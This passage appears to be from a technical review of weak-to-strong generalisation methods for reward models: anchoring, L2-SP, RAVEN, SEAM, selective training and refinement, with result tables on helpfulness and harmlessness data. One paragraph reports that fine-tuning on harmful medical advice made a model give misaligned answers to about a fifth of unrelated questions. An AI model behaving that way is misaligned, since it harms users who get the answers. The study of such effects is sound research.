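- Lower-rank LoRA gives the student fewer ways to change, by reducing the rank of the added weights from 16 to 8.
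- L2-SP adds a penalty on the squared distance between the student's weights and the original ones.

The table gives gains over the supervisor in percentage points, with the confidence term for comparison.

| Method | Source gain | Gain on Anthropic Helpful | Gain on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Lower-rank LoRA | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
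| Weight interpolation, keeping 75% of the change | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| L2-SP, weight 0.001 | 2.30 | 5.63 | 7.33 |
| L2-SP, weight 0.0001 | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| L2-SP, weight 0.00001 | 2.26 | 6.16 | 7.58 |
| Confidence term | −2.12 | 8.06 | 7.64 |
| Anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every alternative beat plain training on both targets, so the plain student's poor transfer from HelpSteer3 was easy to improve on. Anchoring's 6.73-point lead over that student on Anthropic Helpful therefore exaggerates how much anchoring stands out from the other alternatives.

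Of the four controls, L2-SP came closest to anchoring. Le and colleagues' main comparison uses the version with a weight of 0.0001, which scored higher than anchoring on UltraFeedback (9.03 against 7.93) but lower on Anthropic Helpful (4.16 against 8.19). Only the second difference exceeds the noise. A weight of 0.00001 narrows the gap on Anthropic Helpful to 2.03 points, which is barely significant. The three L2-SP results on that dataset also show no clear trend, so at least some of the differences between them are probably chance. Penalising hidden states seems to work better than penalising weights here, but the evidence comes from one model and one source.

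Mukhoti and colleagues found a clearer advantage on images. In their satellite test, L2-SP reduced the average loss on other datasets from 5.7 points to 2.6, whereas the feature penalty eliminated it. They point out that two sets of weights can be far apart and still produce similar outputs. A penalty on weights can therefore block harmless changes.

Weight interpolation was sensitive to how much of the weight change from training was kept. Keeping half instead of three-quarters left the student 17 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3, and keeping a quarter left it close to chance. A likely reason is that the scoring layer and the hidden states adapt to each other during training, so undoing part of the change leaves them mismatched.

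Theory gives some reason to expect early stopping to help. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on weak labels can bring out a feature the strong model already has, and that stopping early preserves the model's features for other tasks. The Llama result fits this, although early stopping recovered only about a third of anchoring's advantage on Anthropic Helpful.

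On the source and both targets, the simpler controls (early stopping, lower-rank LoRA and weight interpolation) all gave lower accuracy than plain training for Qwen trained on HelpSteer3. Anchoring brought the student back above its supervisor on the source and added 4.5 points on UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues did not test L2-SP on Qwen. They also did not test the two-stage method that worked best for Kumar and colleagues, which trains the scoring layer first, though it would be easy to try.

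### How strong the penalty should be, and where it applies

Le and colleagues tried three values of λ with Llama on HelpSteer3, chose 0.0001 because it gave the highest accuracy on held-out source data, and used that value everywhere else. They later repeated the comparison on Qwen. Setting λ to zero is the same as plain training, so the plain student's accuracy can be used as the result for a fourth value.

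| Models | Test | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0 (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 76.61% | 76.72% | 77.60% | 75.74% |
| Llama, trained on HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 58.21% | 60.06% | 61.15% | 54.42% |
| Llama, trained on HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 70.22% | 70.58% | 71.82% | 68.69% |
| Qwen, trained on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 77.37% | 77.84% | 77.84% | 76.56% |
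| Qwen, trained on UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 60.55% | 62.95% | 65.22% | 63.46% |
| Qwen, trained on UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 69.73% | 70.16% | 70.49% | 70.82% |

For Llama, accuracy on all three tests rises as λ falls to 0.0001, the smallest nonzero value tried, but is lower at zero. The best value must therefore be below 0.001, but it could be on either side of 0.0001. Testing 0.00001 would have been an obvious next step.

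Too strong a penalty can make the student worse. On Anthropic Helpful, Qwen's anchored student did worse than the plain one when λ was 0.01, but better when it was 0.0001. On HelpSteer3, none of the three λ values beat plain training, though the differences are small. Anyone applying the published λ to another model should therefore also test a few smaller and larger values.

Le and colleagues also tested a version that anchors two middle layers, halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network, and leaves the last layers free to adapt. It averages the same distance over the two layers. Anchoring the last layer gave higher accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, but the only difference clearly larger than the noise was on Anthropic Helpful with Llama, where accuracy was 61.15% with the last layer anchored and 57.38% with the middle layers anchored.

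Mukhoti and colleagues found the opposite for images, where penalising only the last layer worked much worse than also penalising earlier ones. The best layer may depend on the type of model or task, and nobody has yet compared the options on both kinds of data with the same setup.

### Does less drift explain the gains?

Le and colleagues tested whether anchoring works as intended by measuring how far the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 had moved from the original model. They used two standard measures of similarity between representations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which examples each model represents as similar to one another. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds patterns in the two models' hidden states that vary together.

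By both measures, the students changed most in the middle and final layers, and the anchored students generally changed less than the others. But a λ of 0.01, which kept representations closer to the original than 0.0001 did, gave lower accuracy on all three tests. Le and colleagues conclude that the student needs to change somewhat to learn the task, and that anchoring helps by preventing excessive change.

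The student trained with the confidence term drifted further from the original model than the anchored student did, but made almost the same gains on the two targets. Low drift is therefore not necessary for good transfer from HelpSteer3, even if it is one way to achieve it.

The linear probes give more direct evidence about what the representations contain. The table adds the anchored student to the two compared earlier.

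| Student | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.07% | 55.06% | 69.33% |
| Confidence term | 70.19% | 58.96% | 70.05% |
| Anchored | 75.19% | 59.95% | 70.25% |

Probes trained on the anchored student's representations were the most accurate on every dataset, though their lead on UltraFeedback was under a point. The better response was therefore easier to identify from those representations, at least on the other two datasets. On HelpSteer3, the probes were less accurate than the students' own scores, so they did not capture all the available information. Le and colleagues did not probe the original model, so we cannot tell how much of the information the probes captured was preserved by anchoring and how much was learned during training.

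Anchored students were also more accurate on the source distribution, which suggests that anchoring does more than protect general features. If that were its only effect, we might expect lower source accuracy, because specialising should help there. A student that cannot move far from its original representations also has fewer ways to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes, which could explain the gain. This makes it more like the student in the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues, where the student's representation is fixed. Measuring how often anchored and plain students repeat their supervisors' errors would test this explanation.

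### Anchoring preserves only what is already there

Anchoring depends on good original representations. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this on 278 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. The models first learned relations between cities, such as distances, and then trained on a new task about angles. Each source example used cities from only the Americas or only the rest of the world, while the target examples mixed the two groups.

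With plain fine-tuning, most models learned the source task well (median accuracy 89%), including many that failed on the target. When Yang and Park penalised changes in the representations, source accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%, and the models that did well on the source also tended to do well on the target. The penalty stopped models with unsuitable representations from learning the source task by reshaping them.

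Anchoring two of the poor models to their own original states did not help them. Pulling their hidden states towards those of a better model raised their target accuracy to 27% and 28%, from close to the level of failed runs. In a test with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, target accuracy was 25.6% with the model's own states as the reference and 40.3% with a better model's states. A better reference might therefore help a reward model more than a better λ. This is consistent with the theoretical analysis in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a strong model can surpass its supervisor only if pretraining has already brought it close enough to a good solution.

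These results suggest an easy check. If an anchored student learns the source badly, its pretrained features may not suit the task. The helpfulness results give this check only mixed support. Qwen's smallest source gain, 0.33 points, came from HelpSteer3. That student fell below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful but gained 4.69 points on UltraFeedback.

Keeping a model's hidden states close to their original values does not protect every kind of behaviour either. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice. This kind of training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After training on the medical data, a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 19.8% of general questions. With Mukhoti and colleagues' penalty on changes to the hidden states, the figure was 20.2%.

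A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities reduced it to 1.6%, but also stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols, which the feature penalty had not. These are single runs, and a stronger feature penalty might have had more effect. The output penalty cannot be used on Le and colleagues' student models, because a new scoring layer has no original outputs to preserve.

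### Choosing the best of four responses

Pairwise accuracy is only a proxy for how well a reward model will guide an assistant. Le and colleagues' best-of-four test is closer to practical use. The table shows how often each Llama reward model picked the best of four responses to an UltraFeedback prompt. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Source | Plain | Confidence term | Anchored |
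|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.2% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 44.2% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 53.6% | 52.8% | 55.5% |

The anchored model did best with all three sources, scoring an average of 2.2 points higher than plain training. If the test used about as many prompts as UltraFeedback has test pairs, only the 3.7-point improvement with HelpSteer3 would be clearly larger than the noise.

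Yang and colleagues tested reward models by picking from up to 405 responses per prompt and by using the models in reinforcement learning. In some of these tests, an ordinary reward model's scores kept rising while the true quality of the responses levelled off or fell. Picking from only four responses is a weaker test and may not reveal this failure.

The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of method. Even the plain student trained on weak labels from UltraFeedback picked the best response 53.6% of the time, 4.7 percentage points more often than the best student trained on another dataset. If a developer can collect prompts and responses like those the reward model will score, and has a supervisor able to label them, training on that data may help more than anchoring.

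## Improving the weak labels before training

Confidence losses and anchoring change how the student responds to the weak labels without changing the labels. Other methods try to improve the labels first, then train the student more or less as usual. Each of these methods has a different source of improvement, and researchers have tested them under different kinds of distribution shift.

| Method | Where the improved labels come from | Shift tested | Needs beyond plain training |
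|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | A weighted average of several weak supervisors | Student's data differ from the supervisors' training data | More supervisors |
| SEAM | The weak supervisor, helped by the strong model's reasoning | Test data differ from the student's training data | Written reasoning for every training pair |
| Selective training | The strong model where it is probably right, the supervisor elsewhere | None for the student | Gold labels from another task |
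| Refinement | The strong model, prompted with weak examples | New sets of questions, in one experiment | A new strong-model answer for every training question |

### Weighting several supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon and colleagues trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their random seeds. The supervisors' accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. A student that learns from the plain average of several supervisors therefore gives a poor one as much say as a good one. RAVEN tries to find the better supervisors without gold labels for the new data:

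1. Train several weak supervisors (usually three) on the old data with gold labels.
2. Run them all on the new data, and set aside the easy examples, on which they all choose the same answer.
3. Train the student on the easy examples only, using the supervisors' average prediction as the label. This stage takes up 10%, 20% or 50% of training, depending on which gives the lowest validation loss.
4. Switch to the full dataset. For each batch, combine the supervisors' predictions using a weight for each supervisor. The weights start out equal.
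5. Take one training step that adjusts the student to reduce its loss, and one that adjusts the weights to reduce the same loss. Rescale the weights so that they are positive and add up to 1.
6. Repeat the last two steps until training ends.

Starting with easy examples prevents a shortcut. In the image experiments, the label is a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions, so the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \theta_i C_i$$

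where $\theta_i$ is the weight of supervisor $i$ and $C_i$ is the student's loss on that supervisor's labels alone. Suppose the three values of $C_i$ are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. With equal weights, the loss is 1.2. Moving all the weight to the first supervisor lowers it to 1.0, even if the student has learned nothing. At the start of training, when the student's classifier is close to random, this would reward whichever supervisor happened to resemble it.

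The loss is lowest when a single supervisor has all the weight, so RAVEN tends to choose the one whose labels best match what the student has already learned from the consensus. Jeon and colleagues explain RAVEN's success by assuming that the consensus is close to the best supervisor's predictions. But if two of the three supervisors shared a mistake, the consensus would often include it, and the weights could move towards those two.

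In most runs, the best supervisor ended up with the highest weight. The exceptions were the runs where the supervisors' accuracies varied more, which is when the choice of supervisor matters most.

The next table gives averages over the wildlife, tissue and satellite images.

| Training | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor (plain training) | 46.78% | 1.8% |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 49.76% | 10.4% |
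| Equal weights, easy examples first | 50.51% | 10.7% |
| Learned weights, all examples from the start | 51.37% | 14.3% |
| RAVEN (learned weights, easy examples first) | 51.97% | 16.1% |
| Separate learned weights for every example | 50.11% | 11.7% |
| Only the best supervisor, chosen with gold labels | 51.66% | 15.0% |

Jeon and colleagues call the rise in PGR from 10.4% to 16.1% a 55% improvement over the equal-weight ensemble. In accuracy, the improvement is about 2.2 points, and about five-sixths of the gap to the ceiling remains. The 2.2 points is based on RAVEN's individual dataset scores in their main results, which average 51.97%. The average printed there is lower and would give an improvement of 1.8 points.

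Going from one supervisor to three raised accuracy more than learning the weights did. Starting with easy examples raised accuracy by only 0.6 points over learned weights alone, and it slightly lowered accuracy on satellite images. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the evidence that this stage helps is weak.

The last row suggests that a developer with a few hundred gold labels from the new data could probably do about as well as RAVEN with a simpler method: testing each supervisor on them and keeping the best one.

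RAVEN left the strong model worse than its weak supervisor less often than plain training did. In the runs on corrupted photographs with retrained supervisors, its PGR was negative for 2 of the 19 corruptions, compared with 14 for plain training.

On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student reached 71.1% with RAVEN, 68.5% with equal weights and 68.6% with plain training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 70.2%, 67.6% and 67.7%. RAVEN thus beat plain training by about 2.5 points for both students. Because the supervisors were only about 4 points below the ceiling, this lead raised PGR to 75% for Llama and 86% for Qwen. Without a distribution shift, the lead shrank to 0.2 and 0.3 points, which suggests that RAVEN addresses a problem specific to unfamiliar data. The larger Qwen student and the two medical students gained at most half a point over plain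 training.

It is not clear why RAVEN worked so well on the reviews. The reported standard deviation of the supervisors' accuracy is less than 0.1 points on the reviews, compared with 6.6 on the wildlife photographs. If those figures describe the spread between supervisors, choosing the best supervisor cannot explain a gain of 2.5 points. Jeon and colleagues tested the parts of RAVEN separately only on images.

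The RAVEN experiments also covered preferences, including a shift from helpfulness to harmlessness. In another experiment, supervisors trained on comparisons of summaries labelled which of two chatbot replies sounded more human. GPT-4o then compared the trained student's replies with those of the same model before this training. It preferred the trained student's replies 70.4% of the time with RAVEN, 68.1% with equal weights and 67.9% with plain training.

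All these tests used the same kind of data that the student was trained on, so they do not show whether a RAVEN student would transfer better to another distribution.

The main drawback is the need for additional supervisors. In the image experiments, each supervisor took up to a day to train on one GPU, while the student took at most an hour, so using three supervisors nearly triples the total training time. If the supervisors were people, several would have to label every example.

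### Letting the strong model explain and the weak model decide

SEAM ("strong empowered and aligned weak mastered" annotation), which Yongqi Li and colleagues published in 2025, splits the labelling between the two models. The pretrained strong model uses general principles to write reasons for a judgement, and the weak supervisor makes the final choice, as a non-expert might decide a question after reading an expert's reasoning.

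Le and colleagues included SEAM in their transfer experiments. The table gives its results on the helpfulness data, in percentage points.

| Models | Source | Source gain | Target | Target gain | Compared with plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | Anthropic Helpful | 9.95 | +8.49 |
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | UltraFeedback | 6.25 | +1.45 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | −13.04 | HelpSteer3 | −6.01 | −10.60 |
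| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | −13.04 | UltraFeedback | −0.46 | −5.44 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | −6.65 | HelpSteer3 | −5.68 | −11.47 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | −6.65 | Anthropic Helpful | 0.17 | −0.43 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | −11.59 | Anthropic Helpful | 8.20 | +8.24 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | −11.59 | UltraFeedback | 5.79 | +5.62 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | −3.42 | HelpSteer3 | 0.55 | −5.02 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | −3.42 | UltraFeedback | 5.49 | +0.34 |
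| Qwen | UltraFeedback | −2.38 | HelpSteer3 | −1.85 | −5.46 |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | −2.38 | Anthropic Helpful | 5.88 | +4.51 |

Llama trained on HelpSteer3 scored 15.67 points below its supervisor on that dataset but 9.95 points above it on Anthropic Helpful, the largest gain of any method on this transfer, ahead of anchoring's 8.19. All six students lost accuracy on their source distribution, by an average of 8.8 points, so NTS is positive for only two of the 12 transfers. SEAM did better than plain training on all four transfers from HelpSteer3, but at least 5 points worse on all four transfers to it.

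The accuracies behind these gains depend surprisingly little on the source dataset, which suggests an explanation. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen student scored 67.6% after training on HelpSteer3, 67.6% after training on Anthropic Helpful and 68.0% after training on UltraFeedback. On HelpSteer3, the three Llama students scored between 58.3% and 58.8%. Across both model families and all three test sets, changing the source dataset moved accuracy by an average of 2.8 points with SEAM and 9.9 points with plain training. With plain training, the student trained on the same dataset it was tested on always scored highest, but with SEAM a student trained on another dataset beat it in five of the six cases.

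SEAM's labels therefore seem to contain a general judgement of helpfulness, probably the strong model's own, and few of the preferences particular to the source. If so, the gain of 9.95 points comes from the strong model's judgement fitting Anthropic Helpful better than the HelpSteer3 supervisor's does, rather than from transfer of anything the student learned from HelpSteer3's annotators. That could still be useful to a developer who wants a general-purpose reward model, but it is a poor sign for alignment, where training is supposed to pass on the supervisor's preferences.

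One way to test this explanation is to have the strong model judge the target pairs without a weak supervisor. Le and colleagues report neither this test nor how often SEAM's labels matched the gold labels, so a problem in how they applied the method could also have caused some of the losses.

SEAM also takes more compute than plain labelling, because the strong model has to write reasons for every training pair, of which there are 8,854 in HelpSteer3 and 57,698 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues left SEAM out of their timing comparison.

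### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

The confidence loss reinforces the student's own choices whether they are right or wrong. Lang and colleagues try to tell these cases apart in their selective method (November 2025), which works as follows:

1. Take a separate dataset with gold labels, such as the science questions in ARC. Have the strong model answer the questions, and record which answers are right.
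2. Use these records to train a classifier, built on the strong model, that predicts whether the model will get a question right.
3. Apply the classifier to the training questions for the new task. Where it gives a probability above 0.8, use the strong model's own answer as the label.
4. For the other questions, keep the weak label but move it slightly towards the labels of similar questions in the same batch.
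5. Train the student on the resulting labels, while continuing to train the classifier on the separate dataset.

Graph smoothing, the adjustment in step 4, is small. Each new label is 90% of the weak label plus 10% of the average label of similar questions. This can change which answer a label favours only if the supervisor gave each answer a probability between about 44% and 56%.

The selective method had the highest accuracy in all six comparisons on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, beating plain training by 2.5 to 5.4 points. The improvement was clearest with GPT-2 supervising on BoolQ, where the confidence loss had pushed the student below its supervisor. The selective method raised accuracy there to 68.6%, nearly 3 points above plain training. But its lead over the best alternative in each comparison was only 0.1 to 2.4 points.

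The student also had an advantage over the alternatives because it trained partly on gold labels from ARC. To measure the effect of these labels, Lang and colleagues trained a student on ARC as a second task without using the classifier to choose labels. The next table gives the results with the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.10% | 80.85% | 81.37% |
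| ARC as a second task, no selection | 89.98% | 82.56% | 82.27% |
| Selection without smoothing | 90.23% | 83.11% | 83.12% |
| Selection with smoothing | 90.60% | 83.39% | 83.85% |

The second task alone produced three-quarters of the improvement on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA. Choosing and smoothing the labels added 0.6 to 1.6 points.

The selective method also depends on the classifier working on questions unlike those it learned from. Lang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a question the model gets right higher than one it gets wrong. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

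| Test questions | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 85.1% | 79.0% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 88.0% | 79.9% |
| Winogrande (commonsense) | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 69.3% | 47.7% |

The ARC classifier did well on other science questions but did slightly worse than guessing on mathematics. The strong model was also less accurate on Winogrande and GSM8K than on SciQ or CosmosQA. The method is intended for hard new tasks that the supervisor cannot judge, and these results suggest the classifier may be least reliable on those tasks. A developer would need gold labels from the new task to check this.

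Lang and colleagues transferred the classifier between datasets but tested each student only on the task it had trained on, so their results do not show whether better labels help on a different target distribution. They also did not test preference pairs, where annotators disagree and it is less clear what counts as knowing the answer.

The method also requires a gold-labelled dataset, the strong model's answers to it, and a second task during training. Replacing ARC with CosmosQA or Winogrande changed accuracy on SciQ and BoolQ by less than a point, so the choice of extra dataset may not matter much for tasks like these.

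### Having the strong model write new answers

When the training labels are written answers, the strong model can replace them with better ones. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, call this refinement. In the main version, they put a few questions with weak answers into a prompt, add a new question, and have the strong model answer it in the same way, before any fine-tuning. They repeat this for the rest of the training questions, then fine-tune the strong model on its answers. The prompt does not include the weak answer to the new question, so mistakes in that answer cannot carry over directly.

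In one experiment, small models had to answer questions like a pirate. Falcon-7B did, but wrongly said that John Wayne had played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. After seeing several other pirate answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

Somerstep and colleagues compared refinement with two other methods, using GPT-4o mini as the student. In bootstrapping, the weak model trains GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o mini. The other method gives every training question two answers, one from the weak model and one from the strong model. It is a substitute for the confidence loss, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not allow. GPT-4o rated the students' answers from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style. The table gives averages over four weak models.

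| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Both answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Refinement kept the content scores high, while bootstrapping passed on the weak models' errors. On AlpacaEval, refinement passed on less of the style than bootstrapping. The training questions came from Dolly, a separate collection, so this experiment included a distribution shift, but it had no unshifted test for comparison. A style of speech is also easier to apply to new questions than a standard for judging answers.

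On mathematics, a harder test, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on weak solutions often made it less accurate than before training, while refined solutions made it more accurate. GPT-4o mini gained little even from refined solutions. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model given no weak supervision.

The strong model can also learn the wrong thing from the weak examples. In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote biographies of famous women in male-dominated jobs and then added factual errors to them. The aim was to train a student that wrote about women more often without repeating the errors. But when the strong model was given the flawed biographies as examples, it picked up a harmful attitude from their false accounts of women's achievements.

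Somerstep and colleagues instead gave the strong model each biography separately and asked it to improve the text. Before training, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an accuracy score of 8.97, and 71% of its stories featured women. These figures were 7.80 and 100% after training on the flawed biographies, and 9.03 and 96% after training on the improved ones. The accuracy test used the same women as the training data, so it shows whether the model repeated particular errors, not whether it became less accurate in general.

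Refinement is fairly cheap. The strong model writes one extra answer per training question, and the OpenAI bill for all the experiments was about $160. None of the experiments trained a reward model on refined preference labels.

### Why refinement works, and why some error remains

Somerstep and colleagues model the strong model as a mixture of ways of answering, which they call concepts. A pirate persona is one concept and an ordinary assistant is another. If $\alpha_k$ is the weight of concept $k$, the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ is

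$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,p(y\mid x,k)$$

Alignment means moving all the weight to the desired concept. The weak supervisor already uses this concept but carries it out badly.

In this model, plain training has to compromise between two flawed sources. Let $b_w^2$ be the supervisor's squared bias, $b_s^2$ the untrained strong model's, and $\eta$ the strength with which training holds the student near its original state. The student's expected error is at least

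$$\frac{b_w^2+\eta^2 b_s^2}{(1+\eta)^2}$$

If both squared biases are 1, this lower limit falls from 1 when $\eta$ is 0 to 0.5 when $\eta$ is 1, then rises back towards 1 as $\eta$ grows, and it never reaches zero.

This is consistent with the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues, because here the student can represent the supervisor's faulty function exactly, so training removes none of its errors.

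Refinement uses the weak examples only to identify the concept. Suppose the strong model starts with a 1% weight on the pirate concept and 99% on the ordinary one, and each weak example is ten times as likely to come from a pirate. After five examples, the odds are $10^5$ to 99 in favour of the pirate concept, a probability of 99.9%. If a worse supervisor's examples were only twice as likely to come from a pirate, the odds would be 32 to 99, a probability of about 24%. Weak supervision can be enough, but a weaker supervisor has to provide more examples. Refinement cannot add a concept that the strong model lacks, because a weight of zero stays at zero.

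For a simplified linear model, Somerstep and colleagues prove that the student's error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}+\sum_{k\neq k^*}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\,e^{-m\rho}$$

where $k^*$ is the desired concept, $d$ the number of input variables, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the answers, $n$ the number of refined answers and $m$ the number of examples in each prompt. The rate $\rho$ is lower for worse supervisors. More refined answers reduce only the part on the left. The part on the right, which comes from choosing the wrong concept, shrinks only with more examples in each prompt.

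*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) finds that refining labels through a prompt leaves an error that more data cannot remove, because a prompt has limited room. With a fixed number of examples per prompt, the strong model will sometimes infer the wrong concept, however many questions it answers. Suppose the ideal student would use one concept 70% of the time and another 30%, and the strong model identifies each correctly 90% of the time. The refined answers would use the first concept 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time, and a student trained on them would learn the 66%, even with unlimited data. The paper finds that plain training also leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

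Somerstep and colleagues then describe a procedure that would, in theory, remove the error. It separates the strong and weak models' answers into concepts and matches each weak concept to the most similar strong one. The student then learns from the weak model how often to use each concept, and from the strong model how to carry it out. This requires concepts distinct enough to separate and match. Somerstep and colleagues consider the procedure impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

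They tried a simple version on the pirate task. They grouped the strong model's own answers into clusters, found the cluster most similar to the weak answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on it. The student learned the style fully and kept its accuracy, whereas refinement passed on only part of the style. The test suited the method because the strong model's answers came from just two personas, one wanted and one unwanted. Separating the many overlapping reasons annotators prefer one chatbot response to another would be much harder.

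## Results on safety datasets

Developers also train reward models to judge how safe a response is. If a student does this worse than its supervisor, an assistant trained with it may learn to give harmful answers. Le and colleagues repeated their experiments on three harmlessness datasets, where plain training transferred fairly reliably and anchoring added little. The confidence term and SEAM did worse than plain training on average.

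### What each dataset counts as better

In Anthropic Harmless, the better response is the one a person judged less harmful. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate annotations for safety and helpfulness, and the better response here is the safer one. RAIL scores responses on several criteria for responsible AI, so a response may be rated better for reasons other than avoiding harm.

The datasets also differ in how predictable their labels are. After training on each dataset's gold labels, the Llama supervisors score 70% on Anthropic Harmless, 86% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 89% on RAIL. Even the strong ceilings reach only about 73% on Anthropic Harmless, so many of its labels are probably close calls or matters of taste.

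Supervisors transfer better between the safety datasets than between the helpfulness ones. The HelpSteer3 supervisor scored 53% on Anthropic Helpful, while the Llama supervisor trained on Anthropic Harmless scored 88.5% on RAIL and 90.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, far above its score on Anthropic Harmless itself. These high scores leave its student less room to improve.

### Gains on the source and on the targets

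The first table gives each student's gain over its supervisor on the source, in percentage points.

| Models | Source | Supervisor's accuracy | Plain | Confidence term | SEAM | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Anthropic Harmless | 70.02% | 3.09 | 3.26 | −6.66 | 3.39 |
| Llama | PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92% | 4.91 | 5.08 | 7.94 | 5.49 |
| Llama | RAIL | 89.21% | 1.03 | −1.34 | −5.14 | 1.44 |
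| Qwen | Anthropic Harmless | 71.80% | 1.48 | 0.05 | −14.71 | 1.48 |
| Qwen | PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97% | 0.82 | 1.23 | 3.36 | 2.21 |
| Qwen | RAIL | 89.31% | −0.51 | −0.82 | −10.28 | 0.00 |

The next table gives the gains on the targets, with the strong ceiling's gain for comparison. The ceiling learned from the source's gold labels.

| Models | Source → target | Supervisor's accuracy | Plain | Confidence term | SEAM | Anchored | Ceiling |
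|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Anthropic Harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.75% | 1.97 | 3.11 | 4.50 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| Llama | Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | 88.49% | 0.00 | −0.31 | −0.51 | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| Llama | PKU-SafeRLHF → Anthropic Harmless | 61.58% | 2.65 | 2.61 | 1.64 | 3.43 | 3.30 |
| Llama | PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 76.98% | 2.26 | 2.47 | 6.27 | 4.62 | 4.21 |
| Llama | RAIL → Anthropic Harmless | 68.62% | 2.44 | 0.79 | −4.74 | 2.62 | 1.61 |
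| Llama | RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.62% | 2.04 | 0.32 | −0.25 | 2.37 | 2.86 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97% | 2.05 | −1.72 | 5.40 | 0.66 | 5.24 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | 82.73% | 0.52 | −0.51 | −1.54 | 1.65 | 4.73 |
| Qwen | PKU-SafeRLHF → Anthropic Harmless | 63.58% | 1.35 | −0.39 | −8.49 | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| Qwen | PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 81.50% | 1.85 | 1.54 | −2.67 | 1.85 | 0.00 |
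| Qwen | RAIL → Anthropic Harmless | 67.75% | 1.53 | 1.88 | −10.79 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Qwen | RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | 91.24% | 1.72 | 3.93 | 1.07 | 2.46 | 4.10 |
| | *Mean* | | 1.70 | 1.14 | −0.84 | 2.10 | 2.71 |

The main results for anchoring again conflict with the full list of accuracies, in five of the 12 transfers. The table uses the main results. Using the full list instead would lower anchoring's mean from 2.10 to 1.99 and would not turn any gain into a loss.

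The plain student beat its supervisor on 11 of the 12 targets and tied on the other. It gained 1.7 points on average, about half its average gain of 3.2 points on the helpfulness targets. The standard error of this average is roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the average gain is probably real, although most of the individual gains are close to what chance could produce.

On the harmlessness data, anchoring beat plain training by an average of only 0.4 points, compared with 1.6 on the helpfulness data. The 0.4-point difference is too small to distinguish from noise. Anchoring also raised the average source gain from 1.8 to 2.3 points. On this evidence, anchoring is a safe choice for harmlessness data but not clearly better than plain training.

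Training with the confidence term did worse than plain training on eight of the 12 targets. The largest gap was 3.77 points, for Qwen trained on Anthropic Harmless and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF. That difference meets even the stricter standard for comparing all the results in a table at once.

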